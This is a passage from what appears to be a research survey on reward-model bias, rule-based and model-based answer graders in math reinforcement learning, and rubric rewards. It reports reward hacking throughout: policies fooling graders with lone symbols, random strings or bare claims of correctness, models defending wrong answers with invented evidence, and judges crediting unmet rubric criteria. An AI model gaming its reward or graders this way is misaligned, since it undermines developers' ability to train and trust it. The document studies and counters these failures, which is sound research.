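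The penalty shortened responses as intended and left MMLU unchanged. At $\lambda = 8$, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 points lower than without a penalty. The policy also became more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The sycophancy measure in the last row showed no clear trend. The differences at $\lambda = 4$ were in the same direction, but most were too small to distinguish from chance. Even at $\lambda = 8$, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

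Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution: correcting one bias moves the optimization pressure to another. They suggest that a policy under pressure to be brief drops its hedges, which the reward model already scores lower. This would explain why confidence rose, but it explains the drop in accuracy less well. Confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the growing mismatch between confidence and accuracy came from the policy getting more answers wrong. The runs without the length penalty show that the penalty caused both changes, but the researchers didn't test whether it did so because the reward model scores confident answers higher. They also tried only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

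Substitution may take a different form in other policies. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of length penalty to three other policies, quality still declined late in training. The remaining problem was overcautious refusals, which are almost the opposite of overconfidence.

### Telling a removed bias from a moved one

Developers often check a correction on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses. They might confirm that scores no longer rise with length and that the reward model still ranks the better response higher. But a policy's behavior after training also depends on the responses it tends to write. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ (a different quantity from the $\beta$ in the gold-score curves), the ideal result of training on a reward $R$ is

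$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, so if two traits often occur together in the reference policy's responses, training that makes one more common will tend to make the other more common too.

Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per standard deviation of extra length and 0.6 per standard deviation of extra confidence, with $\beta = 1$. The developer removes the reward for length. The table shows how many standard deviations training shifts the average response for two reference policies with normally distributed responses.

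| Reference policy | Length, original reward | Length, corrected reward | Confidence, original reward | Confidence, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and confidence unrelated | 1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Longer answers hedge more (correlation −0.6) | 0.64 | −0.36 | 0 | 0.60 |

With the first policy, the correction removes only the length bias. With the second, the rewards for length and confidence had been canceling each other out, because longer answers contain more hedges, so removing the length reward lets confidence rise. The reward model and the correction are the same in both cases, so every score on a fixed audit set is also the same.

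Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version of this. They construct four reference policies that produce identical measurements on the audit set, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in it. The same correction succeeds for the first policy, succeeds with a side effect for the second, moves the bias for the third and overcorrects for the fourth. Enlarging the audit set or adding more qualities doesn't help.

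The same thing can happen with published corrections. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates the effect of length on scores and subtracts it. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together, but rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among responses to the same prompt, which are the only responses that best-of-$n$ sampling compares. When they used the corrected reward models to choose among 64 answers to each math problem in a set, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, and the accuracy of the other four changed by less than a percentage point.

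Audit scores still partly predict how well a reward model will work in use. Wen and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that ten reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-$n$ results and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained with PPO. Those correlations are high enough to pick out a very poor reward model, but not to confirm that a correction worked.

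To test a correction to the reward, a developer has to optimize against both the original and the corrected reward, through best-of-$n$ sampling or a short training run, and compare the responses. The correction has succeeded if the true reward went up and no other unwanted trait shifted. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second reference policy from a different model family.

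This method covers only the traits that someone thought to track, and it needs a good measure of the true reward. In the length-penalty experiment, a developer who checked only MMLU would have found no harm.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that propose ways to correct biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that its correction had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

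Five methods lowered some measure of true quality in at least one setting. One of them adds a length penalty to training on preference pairs. At one setting, the share of its summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the reference fell from about 56% to about 45%. The evidence against two of the five methods comes from re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues. One of those two methods is by Fein and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind the re-tests. That method improved results for four of five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

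Twelve more papers measured the responses of optimized policies and found an overall improvement, but didn't check a full set of other traits. The remaining 13 either didn't measure such an improvement or didn't isolate the effect of the correction. These methods may still have worked, and some of the reported gains are large. One method raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 33% to 52%, with shorter responses. Confidence rose in the length-penalty experiment, but no paper in the review measured it after optimization.

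### Errors that training left alone

The runs without a length penalty are evidence against the idea that a policy exploits every error in a reward model. Fein and colleagues found that this reward model penalizes hedged answers, yet after 600 steps of training on its scores, the policy's confidence and TriviaQA accuracy were the same as at the start. One possible reason is the cancellation described in the invented example. Answers became slightly longer in these runs, and if the longer answers also hedged more, that could have offset the reward for sounding sure.

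Some errors may also be too rare in a policy's responses for training to reinforce. Lamparth and colleagues summarize a separate audit of the same reward model, which tested 17 traits. Ten of them raised the score even though a strong language model judged that they made responses worse, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. The auditors caution that a policy won't necessarily learn such traits, and few models ever put triple spaces between words.

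Training in these runs was fairly constrained, though. The KL penalty was 20 times as strong as the one DeepSeek used for R1, and a 256-token limit during training left little room for longer responses. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs that preference training makes models more assertive. The models they compared also differed in other ways, but the finding is a reason not to assume that confidence would have stayed flat in a much longer run.

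Correcting for one trait can also change how exploitable another is. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people describing a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore unintentionally favor flattery, although measured sycophancy didn't rise in the researchers' own training runs.

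### Faults that raters can't see

A reward model covers only what its raters can perceive, so it may miss a quality entirely. Gao and colleagues mention an early experiment in which people judged videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot learned to position its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

People can miss faults in text in a similar way. Research reviewed by Lamparth and colleagues found that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive writing. In one set of experiments by Wen and colleagues, raters had limited time to check answers. Models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and approval rose while correctness barely changed. Models trained on programming tasks learned to write less readable code that still passed the tests the raters wrote. A learned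 reward model can leave errors undetected when raters don't have enough time to find them, much as a test suite does when it lacks the right test.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't close this gap, because if human raters miss a fault, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly won't penalize it either. Additional labels helped in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues because the gold model that produced them was also used to measure success. Developers would need to help raters notice more faults, for example by giving them more time, letting them run the code or showing them the robot from a second angle.

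## Mathematics answers graded by rules, by models and by both

A preference reward model's errors are hard to count because raters' comparisons don't reflect the faults that raters miss. But most training questions in mathematics come with an answer key, so a program and a language model can grade the same response against the same key. Researchers can then compare the two graders' mistakes directly and see how each kind of mistake affects training.

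### Correct answers that programs reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets used for reinforcement learning and gathered 8,000 responses from weaker and stronger models. GPT-4o labeled each response by comparing its final answer with the answer key. Two people also labeled a sample of 1,000 responses, and their labels almost always matched GPT-4o's.

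Three widely used answer checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher on all four collections, meaning that almost every response they accepted was correct. The table shows their recall, the share of right answers they accepted, on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column comes from a separate collection that covers subjects such as physics and finance.

| Answer checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science and other subjects |
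|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The 86% that Huang and colleagues give as the average recall of rule-based checkers is the figure for VERL, which mainly compares strings. The other two checkers can interpret mathematical notation, and their recall averages 92% and 93% on the four math collections.

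One rejected response gave an angle as 45°, while the key had π/4. Another question asked for the number of points where the diagonals of an $n$-sided polygon intersect inside it. The key had $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four of the $n$ corners, and the response gave the same quantity as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. A programmer could add a rule for each case, but the next set of questions would need more rules.

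The rules' recall was also lower on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only the stronger models can solve and whose answers take forms the rules don't cover. If so, a rule-based checker that works well at the start of training will reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

The problem is worse when the answer is an equation, a set or a matrix. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collected 168 such cases in which the Hugging Face checker, Math-Verify, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 94% of them. But o3 can also accept incomplete answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which o3 accepted a response that listed only some of a problem's many solutions, while three rule-based checkers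 rejected it.

### Spaces, periods and the number 10,000

Many wrong rejections result from an answer's formatting rather than its mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. With Math-Verify's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. For example, the checker could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a period.

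Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the answers they both judged. Xin's figures show that the reward can depend heavily on a setting that research papers rarely mention. They don't predict how many correct answers a checker would reject in training, because models don't produce all of the variants equally often.

Xin also found a checker that accepted wrong answers because it allowed numerical answers to differ from the key by up to 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer it could parse when the number was 10,000 or more. This tolerance is sensible for a measurement but not for a count, where being off by one is a common mistake. A policy probably can't exploit it much, since it has to come very close to the right number to benefit.

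These results weaken the claim that verifiers check their narrow condition perfectly. Comparing two numbers is exact, but the program must first find the answer and interpret its notation, and most errors occur in those two steps. The translation step before a proof checker causes similar errors.

### What a wrong rejection costs

Suppose all eight responses to the angle question are right, but four use radians and four use degrees. The checker accepts only radians, so GRPO gives the responses in radians an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The policy learns to use radians, which does no harm. If all eight responses use degrees, the policy learns nothing from the question.

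Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in their arithmetic experiments, with a verifier that rejected every answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software. Both then improved at arithmetic, although later than with a correct verifier. But a policy can't work around a checker that rejects all answers in some area of mathematics, so training can't improve the policy there.

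When a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, rejecting correct responses can matter even if it only slows learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Fixing these wrongful rejections raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5. The 38.5% is a share of rejected responses, so it isn't comparable with recall.

### Sending rejected answers to a model

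A model-based grader can recognize that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a special rule, but it is more likely to accept wrong answers. In another study from the same survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard set of math problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The factor $J$, which measures the strength of the learning signal under random errors, is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model.

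Huang and colleagues therefore used the Hugging Face checker to grade every response first, then had a language model review only the responses the checker had rejected. Adding a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters raised recall on the DeepScaleR questions from 93.5% to 96.8%, while precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

They then used several versions of this combination to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. One version used the small reasoning model as it was. Another used a copy fine-tuned for grading on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. They also tried general-verifier, a separately developed grader of the same size, 1.5 billion parameters. The first two columns of results show averages over six math benchmarks, and the last shows scores on a graduate-level science test. Each score comes from the best point in the run.

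| Who reviews the rejected answers | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Nobody (rule alone) | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Small reasoning model | 57.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned small model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Recovering some of the wrongly rejected answers raised scores by about two points in mathematics and by 3.6 points on science questions, where the rule recognized fewer than half of the right answers. The small reasoning model added 25.7% to the training time, but the rule-only run didn't catch up even when it trained for longer.

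The fine-tuned grader did much worse in training than its test results suggested. At regular points in the run, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o independently grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions. On DeepScaleR, the two sets of grades matched closely until about step 450, when the fine-tuned grader's reward jumped and GPT-4o's fell steeply. The grades also diverged near step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and after about step 200 on the science questions, where even the policy's best score was slightly below its score before training.

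### Meaningless answers that passed

The policy had largely stopped answering the questions. Most of its exploits were either a single symbol or a long string of random characters. In one case, the grader's written reasoning treated a lone opening bracket as a set containing the correct number, and judged the set equivalent to the number. The grader had been given the answer key, so it could fill in what the policy had left out.

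On the original test set, fine-tuning had raised the grader's average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% among responses that the rule had rejected. The combined system barely changed on DeepScaleR questions, with precision going from 98.6% to 98.3% and recall from 96.8% to 97.3%. These figures give no indication that only one of the two versions would survive training.

The test set and the fine-tuning examples both consisted of models' ordinary attempts to solve problems, so neither would have included many single-symbol answers. A grader can therefore be highly accurate on ordinary attempts but very inaccurate on a few strange answers, and a policy can learn to write those every time. The worthless comments in the four-quality example had the same effect.

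Huang and colleagues tested for such weaknesses directly by trying 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers on 471 problems. These included stray symbols, random text and bare assertions that the answer was correct. The small reasoning model accepted them 12.3% of the time on average, and fine-tuning raised this to 18.8%. The fine-tuned version accepted stray symbols 29.5% of the time. At that rate, a stray symbol would receive about three times as much reward on average as a real attempt on a question that the policy solves one time in ten, but less than a real attempt on a question that it solves half the time.

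But a weakness on this test didn't always lead to trouble in training. The original small model accepted stray symbols 23.6% of the time, and the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find the weakness. The policy may also have missed it by chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a policy trained on one judge collapsed with 5 of 10 random seeds, mostly by giving empty answers. If that is typical, one successful run is weak evidence that a grader is safe.

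Larger graders were usually, but not always, harder to fool. A general Qwen model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the meaningless answers, while a version of the same size specialized for mathematics accepted 12.0%. In another study in the survey, single symbols and generic opening phrases fooled the general Qwen model 66.8% of the time and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time, so GPT-4o is a useful but imperfect independent judge. That study used different phrases, and probably different instructions to the grader, so a low rate on one set of attacks may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

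The fine-tuned grader shows that high accuracy on ordinary responses isn't enough, but accuracy still has some value as a first filter. According to Gupta and Joshi, one group found that judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse, while judges with at least 92% improved it.

### Graders that give only a verdict

Unlike the graders above, which write out their reasoning before they decide, the xVerify model outputs only "correct" or "incorrect". On the 13 kinds of meaningless answer, its 3-billion-parameter version was wrong 0.4% of the time and its half-billion-parameter version 0.1%.

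Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A grader that reasons in text can make a mistake partway through, as the one with the bracket did, and then base its verdict on that mistake. A grader that gives a direct verdict avoids this problem because it writes no intermediate text. It may also benefit from being trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which should teach it to ignore irrelevant wording.

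They then used the larger xVerify to review rejected answers in a training run on DeepScaleR. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at the points they reported. By step 550, the policy solved 21.7% of problems from the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.4% at the best point of the run with the small reasoning model.

This is good evidence that xVerify is robust, but weaker evidence that the direct verdict is the reason. xVerify was trained on different data from the other graders, and the version used in training was twice as large as the one that failed. Size can't be the full explanation, since the smallest version resisted the attacks best. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same examples, one with written reasoning and one without. The general-verifier also reasons in text and accepted 7.7% of the meaningless answers, yet the policies trained with it showed no sign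 of hacking.

Developers can also train a grader on the answers that fool it. Gupta and Joshi report that in one experiment this cut the average number of wrong acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse seen before. A new search still found inputs that fooled the repaired graders between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### A rule as a gate

In the combination above, the model can overturn the rule's rejections, which recovers right answers but also lets nonsense through. In HERO, the method in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, a learned reward model only ranks responses that received the same verdict from the rule, so it can never overturn that verdict.

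Tao and colleagues first tested rule-based checkers and a reward model on 750 responses to math problems whose answers are hard to check. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, gives a score, so they had to choose a cutoff for accepting an answer. With a cutoff of 1, it accepted 91.7% of right answers and 46.4% of wrong ones. With a cutoff of 7, it accepted 62.4% of right answers and 18.1% of wrong ones, which is worse than the rule-based checker on both measures.

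HERO starts by rescaling the reward model's scores separately for accepted and rejected responses. If $s$ is a response's score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among responses with the same verdict, then

$$z = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The value of $z$ runs from 0 for the lowest-scored response to about 1 for the highest. The reward is

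$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the rule rejects the response} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta z & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones receive rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. The invented group below has two responses of each kind, and the last column gives their advantages under the GRPO formula.

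| Response | Rule | Reward model's score | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right and clear | Accepts | 8 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| B: right but clumsy | Accepts | 4 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| C: right, in a form that the rule can't read | Rejects | 9 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| D: wrong | Rejects | 1 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

If the reward model were the only signal, C would have the largest advantage. HERO instead pushes the policy away from C, although slightly less than from D. The numbers would be the same if C were a wrong answer that the reward model scored just as highly. The gate stops such an answer from outranking a right one that the rule accepted, but it can't recover a right answer that the rule rejected.

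The reward model has much more influence when the rule grades every response in a group the same. Suppose the rule rejects all four responses and the reward model scores them 9, 5, 3 and 1. With the rule alone, every advantage would be zero. Under HERO, the advantages are +1.52, +0.17, −0.51 and −1.18, the same as the reward model would produce without any gate. The width of the band doesn't matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In these groups, the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses that score well because of a bias about length or confidence.

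HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores for a prompt and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average, the weight is

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

With the defaults $w_{\min} = 0.5$ and $w_{\max} = 2$, a prompt with average variation has a weight of 1.25. Tao and colleagues write the final reward as $w\hat r$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel $w$, so the weight can affect training only if the software applies it after the division or skips the division. If it skips the division, a narrow band would also limit the reward model's influence in groups with a single verdict.

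### Easy and hard answers to check

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems at a time. Each cell in the table gives the model's average score on four tests with easy-to-check answers, then its average on two tests with hard-to-check answers. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
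|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4, 54.6 | 58.3, 57.1 | 62.0, 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1, 53.7 | 47.4, 54.2 | 56.8, 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1, 54.0 | 56.1, 58.9 | 58.8, 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison. It also had the highest average with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model, and it beat two model-based graders used in place of the rule. The rule alone did worst when the training problems were hard to check, and it slightly lowered the score on the easy tests, presumably because it rejected nearly every response and left the policy with little to learn from.

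The largest gain on hard-to-check tests, 9.2 points over the rule alone, came from training on easy-to-check problems. The rule is reliable on those problems, so the gain can't come mainly from partial credit for wrongly rejected answers. More likely, the reward model helped by ranking responses that the rule had scored the same. When Tao and colleagues graded only the rejected responses more finely, the score on one hard-to-check test rose from 62.2 to 68.4. It rose to 65.2 when they did this only for accepted responses, and to 73.2 when they did it for both.

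The gate also mattered. A weighted average of the rule's verdict and the reward model's score did about as well as the rule alone, whatever the weights. In such an average, a wrong answer can rank above a right one if the reward model scores it enough higher. Replacing the reward model with one ten times as large made little difference.

The results on hard-to-check problems are less certain for two reasons. First, a problem counted as hard to check if a generated solution failed the rule, but the solution could have failed because it was wrong, so the training set probably mixes problems that have unusual answer formats with problems that are simply difficult. Second, GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check tests, and it may share o3's tendency to accept incomplete answers.

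Without the gate, the reward model could cause training to collapse. In one run on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard math test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then to nearly zero. The same reward model caused no collapse on easy-to-check problems. In the results table, it has a respectable score even after training on hard-to-check problems, presumably because that score was measured before any collapse. If so, HERO's score in the same row doesn't show whether the gate would have prevented a collapse in a longer run. The gate offers little protection if the rule rejects every response in a group.

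Gupta and Joshi describe a similar method that did work. They used a process reward model, which scores individual steps, only when every response to a question had failed the rule. This avoided the reward hacking they saw when the process reward model supplied the whole reward. That hacking had cut a small model's grade-school math score from 71.1 to 31.2. A learned score may therefore be tolerable on questions where every response fails the rule, if the rest of the training rewards answers that the rule accepts.

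Neither HERO nor the rule checks how a response reached its answer. A response with flawed reasoning and a correct final answer passes the gate, and only the reward model might rank it lower. That ranking has no effect if the response is the only accepted one in its group.

### Correct answers that got shorter

A rule that checks only the final answer also leaves the length and completeness of the explanation unchecked. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. They used rules for the roughly three-quarters of questions with checkable answers and a learned score for the open-ended ones. As the accuracy reward rose, the model's responses became steadily shorter, and many were incomplete.

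To counter this, they added a penalty for wrong responses that were shorter than the shortest correct response in the group. If $\ell_i$ is the length of a wrong response and $\ell_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest correct one, the added reward is

$$-\min\{\max(\ell_{\min} - \ell_i,\, 0),\; P_{\max}\}$$

where $P_{\max}$ is the largest penalty allowed. If the shortest correct response has 120 words, a wrong one with 90 words loses 30 points, or $P_{\max}$ if that is smaller. A wrong response with 150 words loses nothing, and neither does any correct response. This is a more cautious rule than a charge for every token, since it never penalizes a short answer that is right. A policy could still avoid the penalty by padding its wrong answers.

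With the length term, responses stopped shrinking. Scores rose by 2.6 and 0.6 points on two of the three math benchmarks, and fell by 0.5 to 1.8 points on the third and on the two non-math benchmarks. The average over all five was 43.1 with and without the term. The accuracy reward left the policy free to shorten its answers, but these results don't show that the shorter answers were less accurate overall. The benchmarks didn't measure whether shorter answers were less useful to a reader.

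## Rubrics scored by a language model

The accuracy reward for image questions did not check whether the answers were complete. A rubric is meant to fill such gaps with a list of narrow criteria that a language model checks. The list covers more than an answer key does, and "does the response mention iron tablets?" should be easier to judge reliably than "how good is this response?"

### From criteria to a reward

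Each prompt usually has its own rubric. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the judge's verdict $g_k$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Some rubrics also list faults, and a response earns the weight of a fault by avoiding it.

In an invented example, a pregnant patient asks why a blood test found low hemoglobin. A short answer gives the main cause and suggests talking to a midwife. A longer answer adds symptoms and treatments but gives the wrong dose of iron.

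| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass | 5 | Met | Met |
| Lists at least three symptoms of anemia | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Advises talking to a doctor or midwife | 2 | Met | Met |
| Contains no medically incorrect statement | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 10/12 = 0.83 |

The judge makes no mistakes here, but the answer with the wrong dose scores higher because the rubric gives more weight to the list of symptoms than to the error.

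Writing a rubric by hand for every prompt would be slow. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, based on a reference answer. The model labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers converted these labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

### What rubrics improved

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one comparison, they tested the model on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% when the judge only rated responses from 1 to 10 during training, 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer, 32.0% when it had a rubric written without a reference answer, and 35.9% when it had a rubric based on one.

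In these rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. This worked better than the weighted sum, which suggests that fixed weights leave out something useful. In the main HealthBench comparison, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the final answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its errors would have looked better than it was. Such exploitation can't explain the gain on a multiple-choice science test, where the best rubric method beat the plain 1-to-10 score by about 7% in relative terms.

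*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares rubrics with trained preference reward models. For each prompt, a language model read responses of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways each could fail. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then scored responses on each item. Where a program could test an item exactly, the researchers averaged the program's result with the Qwen model's score. They used the totals to label one response in each pair as preferred and the other as rejected, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pairs.

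InFoBench and FollowBench, in the table below, test whether a model follows detailed instructions. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's, and the figures here adjust for style or length.

| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
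| Skywork reward model, 27 billion parameters | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8 billion parameters | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with a checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist did best on detailed instructions and Skywork on general quality, so the title somewhat overstates the results. However, the checklist was the only signal that improved scores on all five benchmarks in the study.

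One prompt was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a jumble of languages. A program that checked whether the text was Spanish also passed both. With the checklist, the judge gave the correct translation 95 and the jumble 0.

In early experiments, the checklist also did not cover cases where models wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist requiring a direct answer without unnecessary information.

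Rubrics can extend a verifier's coverage too. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalize spurious reasoning steps that an answer checker would accept. It also cites a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed-form problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

### When the judge credits too much

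*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier *Rubrics as Rewards*, is less favorable to the method. It distinguishes two problems that can go unnoticed when scores rise. A judge can credit a response for a criterion it doesn't meet, which is a failure of exactness. A response can also meet more criteria and still be worse overall, which is a failure of coverage.

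To find the judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same rubrics to the same responses. The table shows how often other judges disagreed with the panel's majority before training.

| Judge | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly rejected, medicine | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
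| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

These are shares of all verdicts, so they overstate how reliable the judges' positive verdicts are. The untrained policy met only about 30% of the medical criteria. At that rate, about three in ten of GPT-4o-mini's positive verdicts would be wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers,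 the share rose about as much for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the 7-billion-parameter one.

The 65% figure covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's reward was false. It would also rise if real improvement slowed while the judge kept making the same number of errors. By the panel's verdicts, the medical policy's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, so the policy kept most of its gain on the rubric. HealthBench scores similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then fell to 0.277. Mahmoud and colleagues put this loss at 25% of the gain, but the scores they list imply 19%.

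The cases where the judge wrongly gave credit fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the response had only implied it or left it out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might prevent about a third of these errors.

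The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of expert-graded medical answers, its members scored 79.7 to 80.9 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts, compared with 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. Since GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel's members, some of the credits it gave and the panel rejected may have been correct. Requiring all three members to reject a credit helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges are worth only about two independent votes.

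Checking every response with three leading models is also expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign that uses only the policy. They show the policy the rubric $C$, have it write responses $y$ to prompts $x$, and average this difference over the words (more precisely, the tokens):

$$\Delta = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write such a response when it can see the rubric. It moves toward zero as the policy learns to write that way without the rubric. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it. A developer could stop training when $\Delta$ stops improving, but this would detect only a failure to learn the rubric, not a fault in the rubric.

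### More criteria met, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubrics by comparing the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. The panel also rated each set of answers from 1 to 7.

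| Quality | Original model | After training |
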